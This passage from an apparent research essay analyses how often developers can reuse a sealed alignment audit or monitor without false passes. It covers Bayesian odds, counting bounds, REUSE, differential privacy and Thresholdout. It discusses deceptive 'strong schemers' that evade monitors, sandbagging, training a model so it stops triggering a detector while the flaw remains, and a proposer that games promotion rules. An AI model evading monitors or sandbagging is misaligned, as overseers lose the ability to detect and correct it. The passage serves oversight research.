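Suppose 1,000 developers are in this position, 500 in each world. On the first attempt, 250 developers in the easy world get a pass, and 225 of their models are aligned. In the hard world, 54 get a pass, and only four or five of their models are aligned. Across both worlds, 75.5% of the models that pass on the first attempt are aligned.

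About 16 of the 500 developers in the easy world will see five failures in a row, compared with about 282 in the hard world. On the sixth attempt, these two groups together get about 38 passes, of which fewer than ten belong to aligned models, so the chance that a passing model is aligned has fallen to 25%.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5% |
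| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

The decline occurs because the failures are evidence that the developer is in the hard world, where most passes are false. None of it comes from overfitting, since the test is as accurate on the eleventh model as on the first and no model has adapted to it. In this example, a developer who wanted better than even odds that a pass is true should accept one on the third consultation but not on the fourth. Consultations are therefore limited even for a developer who follows MacDermott's procedure perfectly.

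An auditor should therefore record every failure and report the count along with the pass. If a company announces only that its model passed, readers can't tell whether the 75.5% or the 25% figure applies. The right limit also depends on the developer's initial beliefs, which are much harder to justify than the accuracy of the test. If the developer had been sure that exactly 10% of ideas work, five failures would not have changed that estimate.

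Restarting from partway through training makes the same problem worse. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the chance of success on the next try depends partly on how far the developer rolls training back. Repeating only the last stage from a saved copy takes much less compute than starting again. But if the saved copy already has the flaw and the last stage doesn't remove it, every new candidate will have it too. The developer is then testing a series of bad candidates, which is exactly the situation the 64% calculation describes.

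### Weak tests and rare successes

Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass in a form that separates the test from the developer's chances before testing:

odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

The ratio in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example it is 90/10, or 9, and the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, so they are even after a pass. An even chance is poor assurance for a system that might deceive its developers. Raising that chance to 90% from the same starting odds would require a likelihood ratio of 81. If aligned models still passed 90% of the time, only about 1.1% of misaligned ones could pass.

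MacDermott accepts that the real numbers may be much worse than in the example. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Discarding a failed model and trying another does not improve that chance. Because a weak test passes most models, a company could get a nearly worthless pass after two or three attempts.

MacDermott points out that several independent detectors could do better together than any of them alone. If 1% of models are aligned, seven such detectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the chance that a model passing all of them is aligned to about 56%. But if each detector passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, fewer than half of the aligned models would pass all seven, and the developer would need about 118 draws on average to get a model that passes. Real detectors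 often fail together, so seven of them would give less assurance than this.

Testing earlier may improve the odds using less compute. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that rejecting models partway through training, while they are weaker, probably works better than rejecting them at the end, when a capable model may easily fool the test. One reader of the later post *When should we train against a scheming monitor* suspected that a model would have to scheme detectably before it learned to hide it well. If so, an early check might catch models that a final audit would miss. Each early check also takes much less compute than a full training run, but it counts as another consultation if it uses the reserved audit.

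A test can even be worse than no test if misaligned models pass it more often than aligned ones, because discarding the failures then leaves models that are worse on average. This might happen with a test that counts confessed mistakes, since a mostly aligned model with a few small flaws would admit to them, while a misaligned model could never confess.

### Training against the monitor or starting over

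Discarding a failed model is expensive, so a developer needs a way to decide when to train against the detector instead. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* offers a formula. The paper divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. A schemer is a misaligned model that hides its aims. The monitor catches weak schemers at least some of the time, but strong schemers evade it.

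In the post's worked example, a developer runs the monitor on several versions of a model trained in roughly the same way, such as earlier release candidates that were not good enough. It flags about 60% of them as weak schemers. The developer assumes that no more than 10% are strong schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned. Training then removes the weak schemers. If it favors neither of the remaining groups, their ratio stays at three to one, so the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, and the chance of a strong schemer, which nobody can detect, rises from 10% to 25%.

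The hope is that training will do more than this and actually teach the model to be honest. The post uses *R* for the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Strong schemers become no more likely than they were before training only if:

*R* ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer) / P(aligned)

In the example, *R* must be at least 3. An *R* of 3 raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers from 3:1 to 9:1, which brings the chance of a strong schemer back down to 10%. According to the post, there is little evidence that training would work that well, so its imagined developer does not train.

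A comment on the post connects this to MacDermott's procedure. Discarding the model and starting again removes only weak schemers, so it gives the result for *R* = 1 as long as the draws are independent. By the post's standard, discarding is also harmful, because it raises the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%. But that standard compares the outcome with keeping the first model, even if it is a known weak schemer, which a reserved audit would block from release. The developer's choice is therefore between training and discarding, and training gives better odds than discarding if *R* is above 1 and worse odds if it is below 1.

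That makes training look more attractive than the post does, but *R* is very hard to measure. The post suggests training against some monitors and checking the result with others whose errors are unrelated, but says this might not hold in untested situations. A critic in the comments doubted that enough unrelated monitors exist to try it, and raised the same two concerns as Schoen, the loss of a detector and companies' incentive to claim success. Discarding failed models avoids both problems and leaves the detector as good as it was, though it takes an average of two and a half training runs in the example.

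The author replied that training is still reasonable for failures that are common but do little harm individually, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. This seems right for ordinary monitors, but it is a weak reason to train against a reserved audit, which developers should use to look for rarer, more serious flaws.

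The framework also supports the lesson of the shared-fate example. The more versions the monitor flags, the higher *R* has to be, even though more examples of bad behavior might seem to make training better. According to the post, training on these examples may turn out well if they all come from one version, but if many versions scheme, some would probably become strong schemers under pressure.

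The weakest part of the example is the assumption that only 10% of the models are strong schemers. The monitor's results cannot test this assumption, because the monitor cannot distinguish strong schemers from aligned models. If the remaining 40% were split equally between the two, a surviving model would have only a 50% chance of being aligned, and the observed failures would be the same.

### When developers learn from failures

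Few developers would redraw at random. After two failures they would at least avoid ideas that resemble the ones that failed, and most would try to work out what went wrong. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that they should, because using a good test to find out which ideas are bad is better than drawing blindly. It points out that Bayes' rule still holds after the developer changes the training process. But both inputs to the formula may change, because what the developer learns can raise the share of aligned candidates and also make misaligned candidates more likely to pass.

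The trade can be worthwhile. Suppose that what the developer learns raises the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 30%. A model that passes would then be as likely to be aligned as before even if the likelihood ratio fell from 9 to about 2.3, with the test letting through nearly 39% of misaligned models instead of 10%. If the ratio fell by less than that, a model that passes would be more likely to be aligned than before.

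However, the developer cannot tell which change has happened. In the case just described, the share of candidates that pass rises from 18% to 54%. It would rise by the same amount for a second developer whose changes produced no additional aligned models but raised the pass rate of misaligned ones from 10% to 50%. A passing model would have a 50% chance of being aligned in the first case and a 17% chance in the second. Both developers would see the pass rate triple and would probably take it as progress.

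MacDermott's argument covers only a developer whose next candidate would have been the same whichever items the auditor had chosen. Taking the next idea from a shuffled list meets that condition, and so does repeating the same recipe with a new random seed, although the new model may fail as the first did. Rewriting the recipe because of a verdict does not meet it, even if the developer never adds the detector to the training objective. Most of the graded responses to a failed audit fall between these cases, and for them the likelihood ratio measured on earlier models may no longer apply.

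MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation is not a blind search. People who build image classifiers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they usually push for the highest score instead of stopping at a threshold. MacDermott argues that much of this work is still trial and error, and that overfitting to validation data has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. That may be true, but it is a claim about experience with benchmarks and does not follow from the arithmetic of rejection sampling.

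The same worry came up earlier in a forum discussion of *Circumventing interpretability* (2022), an article by the AI safety company Conjecture on how models might defeat tools that read their internals. One participant agreed that using such a tool only to select models puts much weaker pressure on it than using it in training. But the participant thought that if developers kept training and selecting models without gaining new insights, they might eventually exploit the tool's blind spots just as using it in training would.

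For a blind search, this is too pessimistic about the value of each pass, which stays constant if the draws are independent. It is right that a developer with no good ideas will eventually get a false pass by persisting. The participant's remedy is new insights, which are the best hope of finding an idea that works. But when they come from the audit's own verdicts, the next candidate is no longer a blind draw, which creates a difficulty for MacDermott. Insights from other detectors, or from throwaway models that never face the reserved audit, would avoid this problem.

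## The case for a budget: counting what pass/fail verdicts reveal

When a developer redesigns the next candidate after each failure, the choice of candidate depends on earlier audit results. But if the audit returned only "fail", the new design can reflect very little about the particular items behind that verdict. This suggests limiting use of the audit according to how much each use discloses. An auditor can set a disclosure budget and calculate in advance how many items the audit needs to support it. The budget controls sampling error but not detector error.

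### Listing the candidates that could have come up

Dwork and colleagues set out this counting argument in 2015. Suppose that everything the developer has learned from the audit so far fits into *b* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Then there are at most 2^*b* possibilities for what the developer has learned. Each possibility, combined with the developer's own data, ideas and random choices, leads to one particular next candidate. So at most 2^*b* candidates could come next, and an observer who knew those data, ideas and choices could list them all before the auditor drew any items.

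An ordinary statistical guarantee holds for any candidate that someone fixed without looking at the items, and every candidate on the list meets that condition. The one that the developer really submits must be somewhere on the list. If each listed candidate has a chance of at most β of getting a misleading score, then:

P(the next candidate gets a misleading score) ≤ 2^*b* × β

Dwork and colleagues draw an analogy between Occam's razor and limiting the length of a holdout's answers. A short hypothesis is less likely to overfit than a long one because there are fewer short ones to choose from, and a short answer from a holdout is safer for the same reason.

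Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, supplies a value for β. It applies to the average of *n* independent outcomes that each lie between 0 and 1, such as a detector that either fires or does not. The chance that this average falls below the true rate by ε or more is at most:

β = e^(−2*n*ε²)

This holds whatever the true rate is. With a tolerated error of 5 percentage points, 600 items make the exponent −3 and the chance at most 5%. Each additional 600 items divide that limit by about 20, so 1,200 items lower it to 0.25%.

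The other tool is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. If 20 candidates each have a 0.25% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one of them gets one is at most 5%. The bound holds even if the events are not independent, which matters here because all candidates are scored on the same items, and an unlucky draw of items may inflate many scores at once.

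Let *N* be the number of candidates that could come up at any point in the process. Putting the two tools together gives the number of items that keeps the total risk below δ:

*n* = ln(*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula for AI agents that do machine learning research, but with 2*N* in place of *N* because it guards against scores that are too high as well as too low. Sampling error causes a false pass in an audit only when the detector fires too rarely, so an auditor can leave out the 2.

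### Stopping at the first pass

We can find *N* by treating the possible verdicts as a tree. Before the first consultation there is only one history, the empty one. Each verdict is either pass or fail, so it doubles the number of possible histories. By the twentieth consultation there are 2^19 of them, and the 20 rounds together contain just over a million possible candidates. The developer will train only 20 of these, and nobody has to write down the rest.

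A developer who stops at the first pass cuts off almost the whole tree. The twentieth candidate can then exist only if the previous 19 all failed, so each round has exactly one history and one possible candidate. Over *k* consultations, *N* is simply *k*:

*n* = ln(*k*/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose, as before, that the auditor wants to fail every candidate whose true firing rate is 10% or more, but now tolerates an error of 5 points, which puts the pass line at a score of 5%. To keep the total risk of a false pass from sampling error to 5%, the auditor needs about 600 items for one consultation, about 1,200 for 20, and about 1,520 for 100. Going from 20 consultations to 100 adds only about 320 items because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of consultations.

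In the earlier example, dividing the permitted error by the number of tests did not cure adaptive overfitting because the developer reused a recipe after it had passed partly by a sampling accident. Closing the audit at the first pass prevents later candidates from benefiting from such an accident. The lower pass line of 73 hits in 1,000, calculated earlier for 20 candidates fixed in advance, therefore also works when the developer redesigns every candidate after every failure. Even if all 20 candidates are bad, the chance that one passes through sampling error is about 5% instead of 64%.

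Nakkiran and Błasiok explain why in *The Generic Holdout* with a thought experiment. A scientist thinks of a hypothesis, pretends that the holdout has rejected it, thinks of another, and continues until there is a long list. Because the scientist has not touched the holdout, the list is independent of it and the usual correction applies. The real process has the same guarantee, because it produces the same hypotheses in the same order, except that it may end sooner. Nobody would carry out the pretend version with frontier models, because it would mean training 20 of them before testing any. In the real process, the developer trains only as many as needed.

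This relaxes the condition on MacDermott's argument for discarding failed models. If sampling error is the only concern, the developer does not need a shuffled list of ideas and may rewrite the recipe after each bare fail verdict. However, a rewritten recipe may still lower the likelihood ratio.

Turning the formula around gives the largest number of consultations that an audit of a given size can support:

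*k* = δ × e^(2*n*ε²)

With 1,000 items, an audit supports 7 consultations. With 2,000, it supports about 1,100, far more than any developer would use. But an exponential formula magnifies errors in *n*. If each of the 2,300 sessions in Anthropic's behavioral audit of Claude Mythos Preview counted as an independent item, an audit of that size would support about 4,900 consultations. If two sessions from the same scenario tend to come out the same way, the safer count is the number of scenarios, about 1,150, and the number of consultations falls to 15. An auditor who relies on this formula needs to be sure that the items are independent, and large sets of scenarios that a language model wrote from a few templates may not be.

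### What more disclosure costs

The logarithmic growth holds only if the audit reports nothing beyond pass or fail and the developer stops at the first pass. If the developer keeps using the same audit after a pass, perhaps for the next model in a series, every sequence of verdicts becomes possible, and 20 consultations require about 3,400 items.

Even a one-word addition to the verdict can raise the number of items required by as much. If the auditor also tells the developer whether each failure was narrow or clear, there are two kinds of failure, so the number of possible histories doubles every round, even though the developer still stops at the first pass. The requirement for 20 consultations rises from 1,200 items to 3,400.

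A report that gives more than pass or fail requires far more audit items. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 messages, about enough to give the score to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If each failure comes with a ten-bit report, 20 consultations need about 26,900 items, even if the developer stops at the first pass.

| What the developer learns | Items needed for 20 consultations | Consultations that 1,000 items support | Consultations that 2,000 items support |
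|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,200 | 7 | 1,100 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after passes | 3,400 | 3 | 10 |
| Ten-bit report with each failure, stopping at the first pass | 26,900 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, about 139 extra items allow twice as many consultations. In the second row, they allow only one more, and in the third row each additional consultation takes ten times as many items. An auditor with 1,000 items who reports scores can therefore guarantee only the first result. This gives the single-consultation rule a statistical basis, but only for audits that report scores.

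A written explanation makes the bound useless. Bertran and colleagues count the possible messages of a given length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By their count, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token page could be any of more than 10^2,500 messages. Showing the developer one such page before a second consultation would require about 1.15 million items. Showing a page after each of 19 failures would require about 22 million.

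### Sufficient sizes, not necessary ones

These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller audit may be just as safe. Even when a page of explanation makes the bound useless, the audit may still be sound. The count treats every string of 500 tokens as equally likely, including gibberish, whereas an auditor's real explanations come from a much smaller set. Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting messages by their probability under a language model, which would give a shorter effective length, but they leave open how to choose the weights. Until someone works that out, an audit that returns long explanations has no guarantee against overfitting.

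Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative when firing rates are low, because it allows for as much variation as a detector that fires half the time would show. A detector that fires 10% of the time varies much less. Bertran and colleagues use a sharper inequality for yes/no outcomes, which narrows their margins by up to about half. For the audit with a 5% pass line, the same kind of inequality cuts the number of items needed for 20 consultations from 1,200 to about 360 with pass/fail verdicts, and from 26,900 to about 8,100 with ten-bit reports. Ten-bit reports therefore still need about 22 times as many items as pass/fail verdicts.

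The union bound is cautious too, because it adds up risks that may overlap. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study a problem very close to the audit loop, in which a company keeps modifying a machine learning algorithm after release and tests each modification on the same data. They found the standard correction too conservative when most modifications are beneficial or highly correlated. Their methods, which account for the correlation, approved substantially more of the beneficial modifications while still controlling the error rate. Successive candidates in an audit are probably correlated too, especially if the developer retrains each one from the same saved copy. If the detector fires on nearly the same items for two candidates, their risks largely overlap, and the union bound counts the overlap twice.

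If a developer continues after passes, however, the inflation can grow with *k*. The coin-flip attack on leaderboards, which needs only one bit per submission, inflates the final score by about 0.32√(*k*/*n*). The counting bound permits at most about 0.59√(*k*/*n*) when *k* is large. So for an audit with a pass line at 50% and a developer who can submit any pattern of answers, a better proof could reduce the required number of items by at most a factor of about three and a half. The attack fails against an audit that closes at the first pass, because about half of the random sheets would pass and the first pass would end the audit.

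### SparseValidate and the Generic Holdout

As a compromise between stopping at the first pass and never stopping, an auditor can limit how many times the less common verdict occurs. A long run of mostly identical verdicts reveals little, because the positions of the few exceptions describe it completely.

Dwork and colleagues use this in a procedure called SparseValidate. The analyst may ask any yes/no question about the holdout, even a complicated one such as whether a model fitted to the holdout resembles the one fitted to the training data. One budget, *m*, limits the total number of questions, and another, *B*, limits the number of times validation fails. When either runs out, the procedure stops answering. A history then has at most *B* failures among *m* questions, which leaves no more than about *m*^*B* possible histories, compared with 2^*m* without the second budget. This suits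 an analyst whose work usually passes validation. Dwork and colleagues leave it to the analyst to use the failures carefully, which for an audit would mean submitting only candidates that have already done well on the developer's own tests.

Nakkiran and Błasiok describe their Generic Holdout as essentially the complement of SparseValidate. It suits cases where failures are common and passes are rare, as one would expect when a developer is struggling to fix a stubborn flaw. The scientist explores one part of the data freely, tests hypotheses on the other part, where each test returns only "true" or "false", and stops after a small number of confirmations. If the scientist makes *k* tests and stops at the *j*th confirmation, the chance of confirming anything false is at most *k*^*j* times the false-positive rate of a single test. For *j* = 1 this is the ordinary correction for repeated testing.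 Nakkiran and Błasiok say the technique is not new, but they complain that scientists routinely break it by looking at how well a hypothesis did and not only at whether it passed.

An audit that allows up to 20 consultations and closes at the third pass has exactly 1,350 possible candidates and requires about 2,040 items. The requirement is the same if the audit closes at the third failure instead. A company can therefore approve three generations of models with one sealed set by using 840 more items than it would need for one generation, provided it decides on the limit before the first consultation.

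An audit that fails every model would satisfy these guarantees, so the auditor also has to check that good models can pass. With 1,200 items and a pass line of 60 hits, a candidate with a true firing rate of 4% passes about 97% of the time. A candidate at 5% passes only about half the time, even though its rate is well under the 10% that the auditor is trying to exclude. Widening the margin makes sound models fail more often, and each of those failures may force the developer to do another training run.

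Somebody also has to keep the data sealed. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose that scientific journals could hold the holdout set, run the tests that researchers submit, and reply with a single bit. An outside evaluator could do the same for an interpretability audit, so that the developer's staff couldn't see the data. The evaluator would need access to the candidate's weights or activations, which is harder to arrange than sending a dataset to a journal.

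### REUSE: a budget with no fixed end

So far the auditor has had to choose *k* before starting. In September 2026 Sun and colleagues published REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a method that works without a limit on the number of rounds. They designed it for the self-modifying agents described earlier. In each round a proposer, which may itself be a language model, offers up to *K* modified versions of the current system. REUSE compares each with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and either promotes one or rejects them all, and the proposer receives only that decision.

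The guarantee depends on two assumptions, the first being that the evaluation set is independent of everything that shapes the search from the start, including the development data and the initial system. An audit would violate this if its items had leaked into the model's training data, or if the same staff had used them to design the training scenarios. Bertran and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own agents, which may have memorized some benchmark data before the experiment began. Counting verdicts does not account for the information that memorized items pass to the next candidate.

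The other assumption is that the evaluation set influences later candidates only through the promotion decisions. The proposer may otherwise use its own data in any way. In a company, people as well as software can violate this assumption. If an auditor looks worried, or takes three days over one candidate and an hour over the next, the developer learns something beyond the verdict.

REUSE tests a candidate by looking only at the items on which it and the current system differ. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these, like a coin that is fair or biased against it. An exact calculation gives the probability of winning at least as many as it did by luck alone, and the candidate is eligible for promotion only if that probability is small enough. How small depends on the candidate's share of the total permitted error. In round *t*, after *p* earlier promotions, the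 share is:

share = δ × 1/[*t*(*t*+1)] × 1/[(*p*+1)(*p*+2)] ÷ [C(*t*−1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

The fractions 1/[*t*(*t*+1)] are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1 over infinitely many rounds, so nobody has to decide in advance when the process will end. The next factor divides the error in the same way among the possible numbers of promotions. The remaining factors count the possible histories and the current candidates. C(*t*−1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds produced a promotion, *K*^*p* is the number of ways to choose the winners of those rounds, and the last *K* is the number of candidates now competing. The shares add up to at most δ over all rounds, histories and candidates.

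The theorem follows from the union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the population that the items came from. REUSE uses half of each share for the promotion test and the other half to calculate a lower limit for the size of the improvement. It adds these limits into a running total, which the system's true progress will exceed with the same confidence. The proposer never sees the total during the search. An auditor could likewise record every score in full without using any of the budget, as long as the developer does not see the record.

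In return for an open-ended process, later candidates have to clear a higher bar. With one candidate per round and a total error of 5%, the first round gets a share of 1.25%. By round 20 the share is about 0.006% if nothing has been promoted, and about six in a billion if there have been three promotions. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

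smallest detectable improvement ≈ √(2*d* ln(2/share) / *n*)

Here *d* is the proportion of items on which the candidate and the current system differ. With 2,000 items and *d* = 10%, a candidate in the first round needs to improve by about 2.3 percentage points. In round 20, it needs 3.2 points if no earlier candidate was promoted and 4.4 points if three were.

A reserved audit tests whether a model is good enough, not whether it is better than the last one, but the same division of error works. Suppose the audit has 1,200 items and the developer stops at the first pass. If the auditor fixes the limit at 20 consultations, a candidate passes if it has 60 hits or fewer. If the auditor sets no limit and divides the error as REUSE does between rounds, the first candidate passes with up to 72 hits and the twentieth with up to 46. The open-ended audit is easier on a developer who succeeds early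 and harder on one who keeps coming back, which seems a sensible incentive.

Sun and colleagues also show that the threshold has to rise for a broad class of rules that promote a candidate when its standardized score exceeds a threshold. They construct a proposer that beats any such rule whose threshold rises too slowly. The proposer attaches a meaningless tweak to each small but real improvement, sized so that promotion depends on whether the evaluation set happens to favor the tweak. After enough promotions, it combines the favored tweaks into one candidate with no real improvement, and the rule promotes it. This is the coin-flip attack carried out by a proposer that sees only promotion decisions. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not cover every audit whose items are pass or fail, but it does show that a developer could pick up sampling accidents along with real progress. In the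 forest-cover experiment, REUSE accepted no false changes.

### When the developer needs to know why a model failed

One objection is that a developer who is told only "fail" has to guess at the cause, and no company will accept that for a model that took months to train. If a rule kept the statistics valid but made repair impossible, companies would abandon it after its first use.

In some settings, however, pass/fail feedback can work about as well as full scores. Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents a series of machine learning tasks and told some of them only whether each new model improved on their best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly beat agents that saw full scores. The one-bit feedback also allowed a guarantee on the accuracy of the validation scores. With 5,000 validation examples and at most seven improvements in 50 attempts, Hoeffding's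 inequality gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, even though about 14 million feedback histories could have led to the seventh. But the agents had plenty of their own training data and only had to raise a score. A developer who wants to remove a tendency to deceive has to find it first, and learning only that the latest model is no better does little to help.

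It is better to get the explanation from separate data. Dwork and colleagues suggest a separate dataset for an analyst who wants corrected estimates as well as a verdict, and Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend a second holdout for reporting how strong a confirmed result is. Similarly, REUSE's proposer receives accuracy, along with error rates for 14 subgroups, from a development set of 20,000 examples, but only decisions from the sealed set.

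An auditor could draw two sets of items from the same population and seal only one. After a failure, the developer would run the detector on the open set and study every hit. For flaws as common as those in the running example, the developer loses almost no useful information this way. A candidate with a true firing rate of 10% will set off the detector on about 100 of 1,000 open items, which is plenty for finding a cause. If a candidate looks clean on the open set but clearly fails on the sealed one, the developer has probably overfitted to the open items and should replace them. This works less well for rare flaws, which may appear in a handful of sealed items but not in the open set.

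An auditor can also limit how much each explanation reveals. Instead of writing a free-form report, the auditor could assign each failure one of eight categories agreed in advance, such as the type of situation in which the detector fired most. Each category carries three bits, so 20 consultations would need about 8,500 items. If the auditor instead allows only one ten-bit report in the whole process, and the developer stops at the first pass, 20 consultations need at most about 2,600 items, whichever failure the developer asks about. Adding noise to the answers can allow more consultations with the same items. The auditor can also explain everything and replace the sealed items afterward, if obtaining new ones is practical.

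The open set protects the sealed items but not the detector, because the developer can see exactly what makes the detector fire and may train the model to avoid triggering it while the flaw remains. Counting histories would not reveal this. Using different detectors on the open set would reduce the risk. The developer would learn less exactly why the model failed the sealed audit, but would have to find a cause that shows up in more than one kind of measurement.

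## Stretching the budget with noise and thresholds

Under the counting argument, reporting scores requires many audit items, because the argument has to account for every answer the auditor could have given. Two other methods aim to provide scores with fewer items. One adds random noise to each score, so that the score hardly depends on any single item. The other withholds a score unless it differs enough from what the developer already knows. For about 20 consultations, thresholds can save many items, but the guarantees for noise require more items than drawing a new set for every candidate.

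### Answers that barely depend on any one item

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group without exposing any individual in it. In an audit, each item takes the place of an individual. The definition compares two sets of items, *S* and *S′*, that differ in exactly one item. A method of answering is differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection *E* of possible answers:

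P(answer falls in *E*, given *S*) ≤ e^ε′ × P(answer falls in *E*, given *S′*) + δ′

The privacy loss, ε′, limits how much one item can change the probability of any answer, and δ′ is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit. The primes distinguish them from the tolerated error, ε, and the permitted chance of error, δ.

Suppose a detector fires on 100 of 1,000 items. Replacing one item changes the count by at most one. If the auditor adds Laplace noise with an average size of ten hits, replacing an item can raise the probability of any given report by at most about 10.5% (a factor of e^0.1), so ε′ is 0.1 and δ′ is zero. The developer still learns roughly how often the detector fires, but almost nothing about which items set it off.

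*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) attributes to Frank McSherry a short argument for why this limits overfitting. If the developer designs the next candidate using only private answers, swapping one audit item for a new one from the same population leaves each possible design about as likely as before. The detector must therefore fire on audit items about as often as on new ones. With ε′ = 0.1, a candidate with a true firing rate of 10% will score at least 9.05% on average, however the developer used the answers.

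A developer who submits the same model 20 times and averages the reports will cancel most of the noise, so the auditor has to add up the privacy loss from every answer. Twenty answers with a loss of 0.1 each give a total loss of at most 2. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers, and nothing the developer does with the answers afterward increases the total. For long sequences, Dwork and colleagues use a formula under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. With δ′ at one in 100,000, that formula gives a smaller total than simple addition only for 29 or more answers, which is more than most audits would involve.

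### Noise and bits in the same units

Dwork and colleagues also found a measure that covers both noise and bit counting. The max-information of an answer, measured in bits, is the largest factor by which learning the answer can raise the probability of any particular set of items. If the answers so far carry *b* bits of max-information, a misleading score is at most 2^*b* times as likely as it would be for a candidate fixed in advance. This bound has the same form as the counting bound, so an auditor can give verdicts in some rounds and noisy scores in others, then add up the bits from all of them.

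With 1,000 items, a score with Laplace noise averaging two percentage points carries about 5.5 bits, if the auditor accepts an extra 1% chance of error. Rounding the score to the nearest two points leaves 51 possible answers, or about 5.7 bits. For a single answer, noise is therefore hardly better than rounding, and rounding is easier to explain to a developer whose model has failed.

### The transfer theorem

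McSherry's argument controls only the average. An auditor wants every score to be close to the truth with high probability, which requires a transfer theorem. Suppose the answers are differentially private and, with probability at least 1 − β, the noise moves none of them by more than α. Then, according to Jung and colleagues, for any positive *c* and *d* the auditor chooses:

P(some answer misses the true rate by more than α + (e^ε′ − 1) + *c* + 2*d*) ≤ β/*c* + δ′/*d*

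The proof uses a thought experiment in which someone redraws the audit items after the last answer, choosing at random from all the sets that could have produced the same answers, in proportion to their probability. The redrawn items are just as likely as the real ones, so the answers must also be close to the scores on them, and therefore to the average score over all such sets. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the true rate. Adding these two gaps gives a bound on how far the answers can be from the true rate.

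Earlier versions of the theorem had much worse constants. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives a statement of the 2016 theorem that requires ε′ to be at most 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, for answers accurate to within 10 percentage points. The 2019 theorem allows an ε′ of about 0.043 for the same tolerance and still leaves half of the allowed error for the noise.

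For a short series of consultations, adding noise requires more items than using a fresh set each time. Under Jung and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise (noise that follows the normal curve), keeping 20 scores all within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence requires about 33,000 items. Twenty separate sets, each used once, would need only about 6,700 items in total. At roughly 300 scores, both methods need about 140,000 items, and noise needs fewer only above that number of scores.

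Better mathematics probably won't make the required audit much smaller. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) compared their bound for Gaussian noise with the error caused by a deliberately harmful series of questions. With 5,000 data points, the two were within a factor of 2.5, even for 50,000 questions. So a much smaller audit would need some assumption about how developers behave.

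The number of rounds matters as well as the number of answers. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared two analyses of about 400 questions each. In one, only the last question depended on earlier answers, and splitting the data gave the lowest error. In the other, every question depended on the answers before it, and Gaussian noise reduced the error. An audit loop that retrains after every verdict is like the second analysis. The auditor could use fewer rounds by testing candidates in batches and reporting only at the end of each batch. Twenty candidates in four batches, with a new set of items for each batch, would need about 1,340 items instead of 6,700.

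### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the best-known method of this kind, gives away information about the holdout only when the analyst has made a mistake. Dwork and colleagues designed it for an analyst who has a training set to explore freely and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

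1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and subtracts one from a budget *B*.
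5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

When the two averages agree, the analyst learns only that they are close, and the noise in the comparison hides how close. The total privacy loss therefore depends on *B* and not on the number of questions. Hardt (2015) wrote in *The reusable holdout* that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small cutoff, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored more than 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate was valid to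 within the four-point threshold. When the researchers made 20 attributes weakly correlated with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than that. The theorem requires a holdout of order

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

for *m* questions, a tolerance of τ and a chance β of any error. The constants are enormous. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof asks for about 1.1 million items. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. So its success is evidence about one kind of analyst and doesn't amount to a guarantee.

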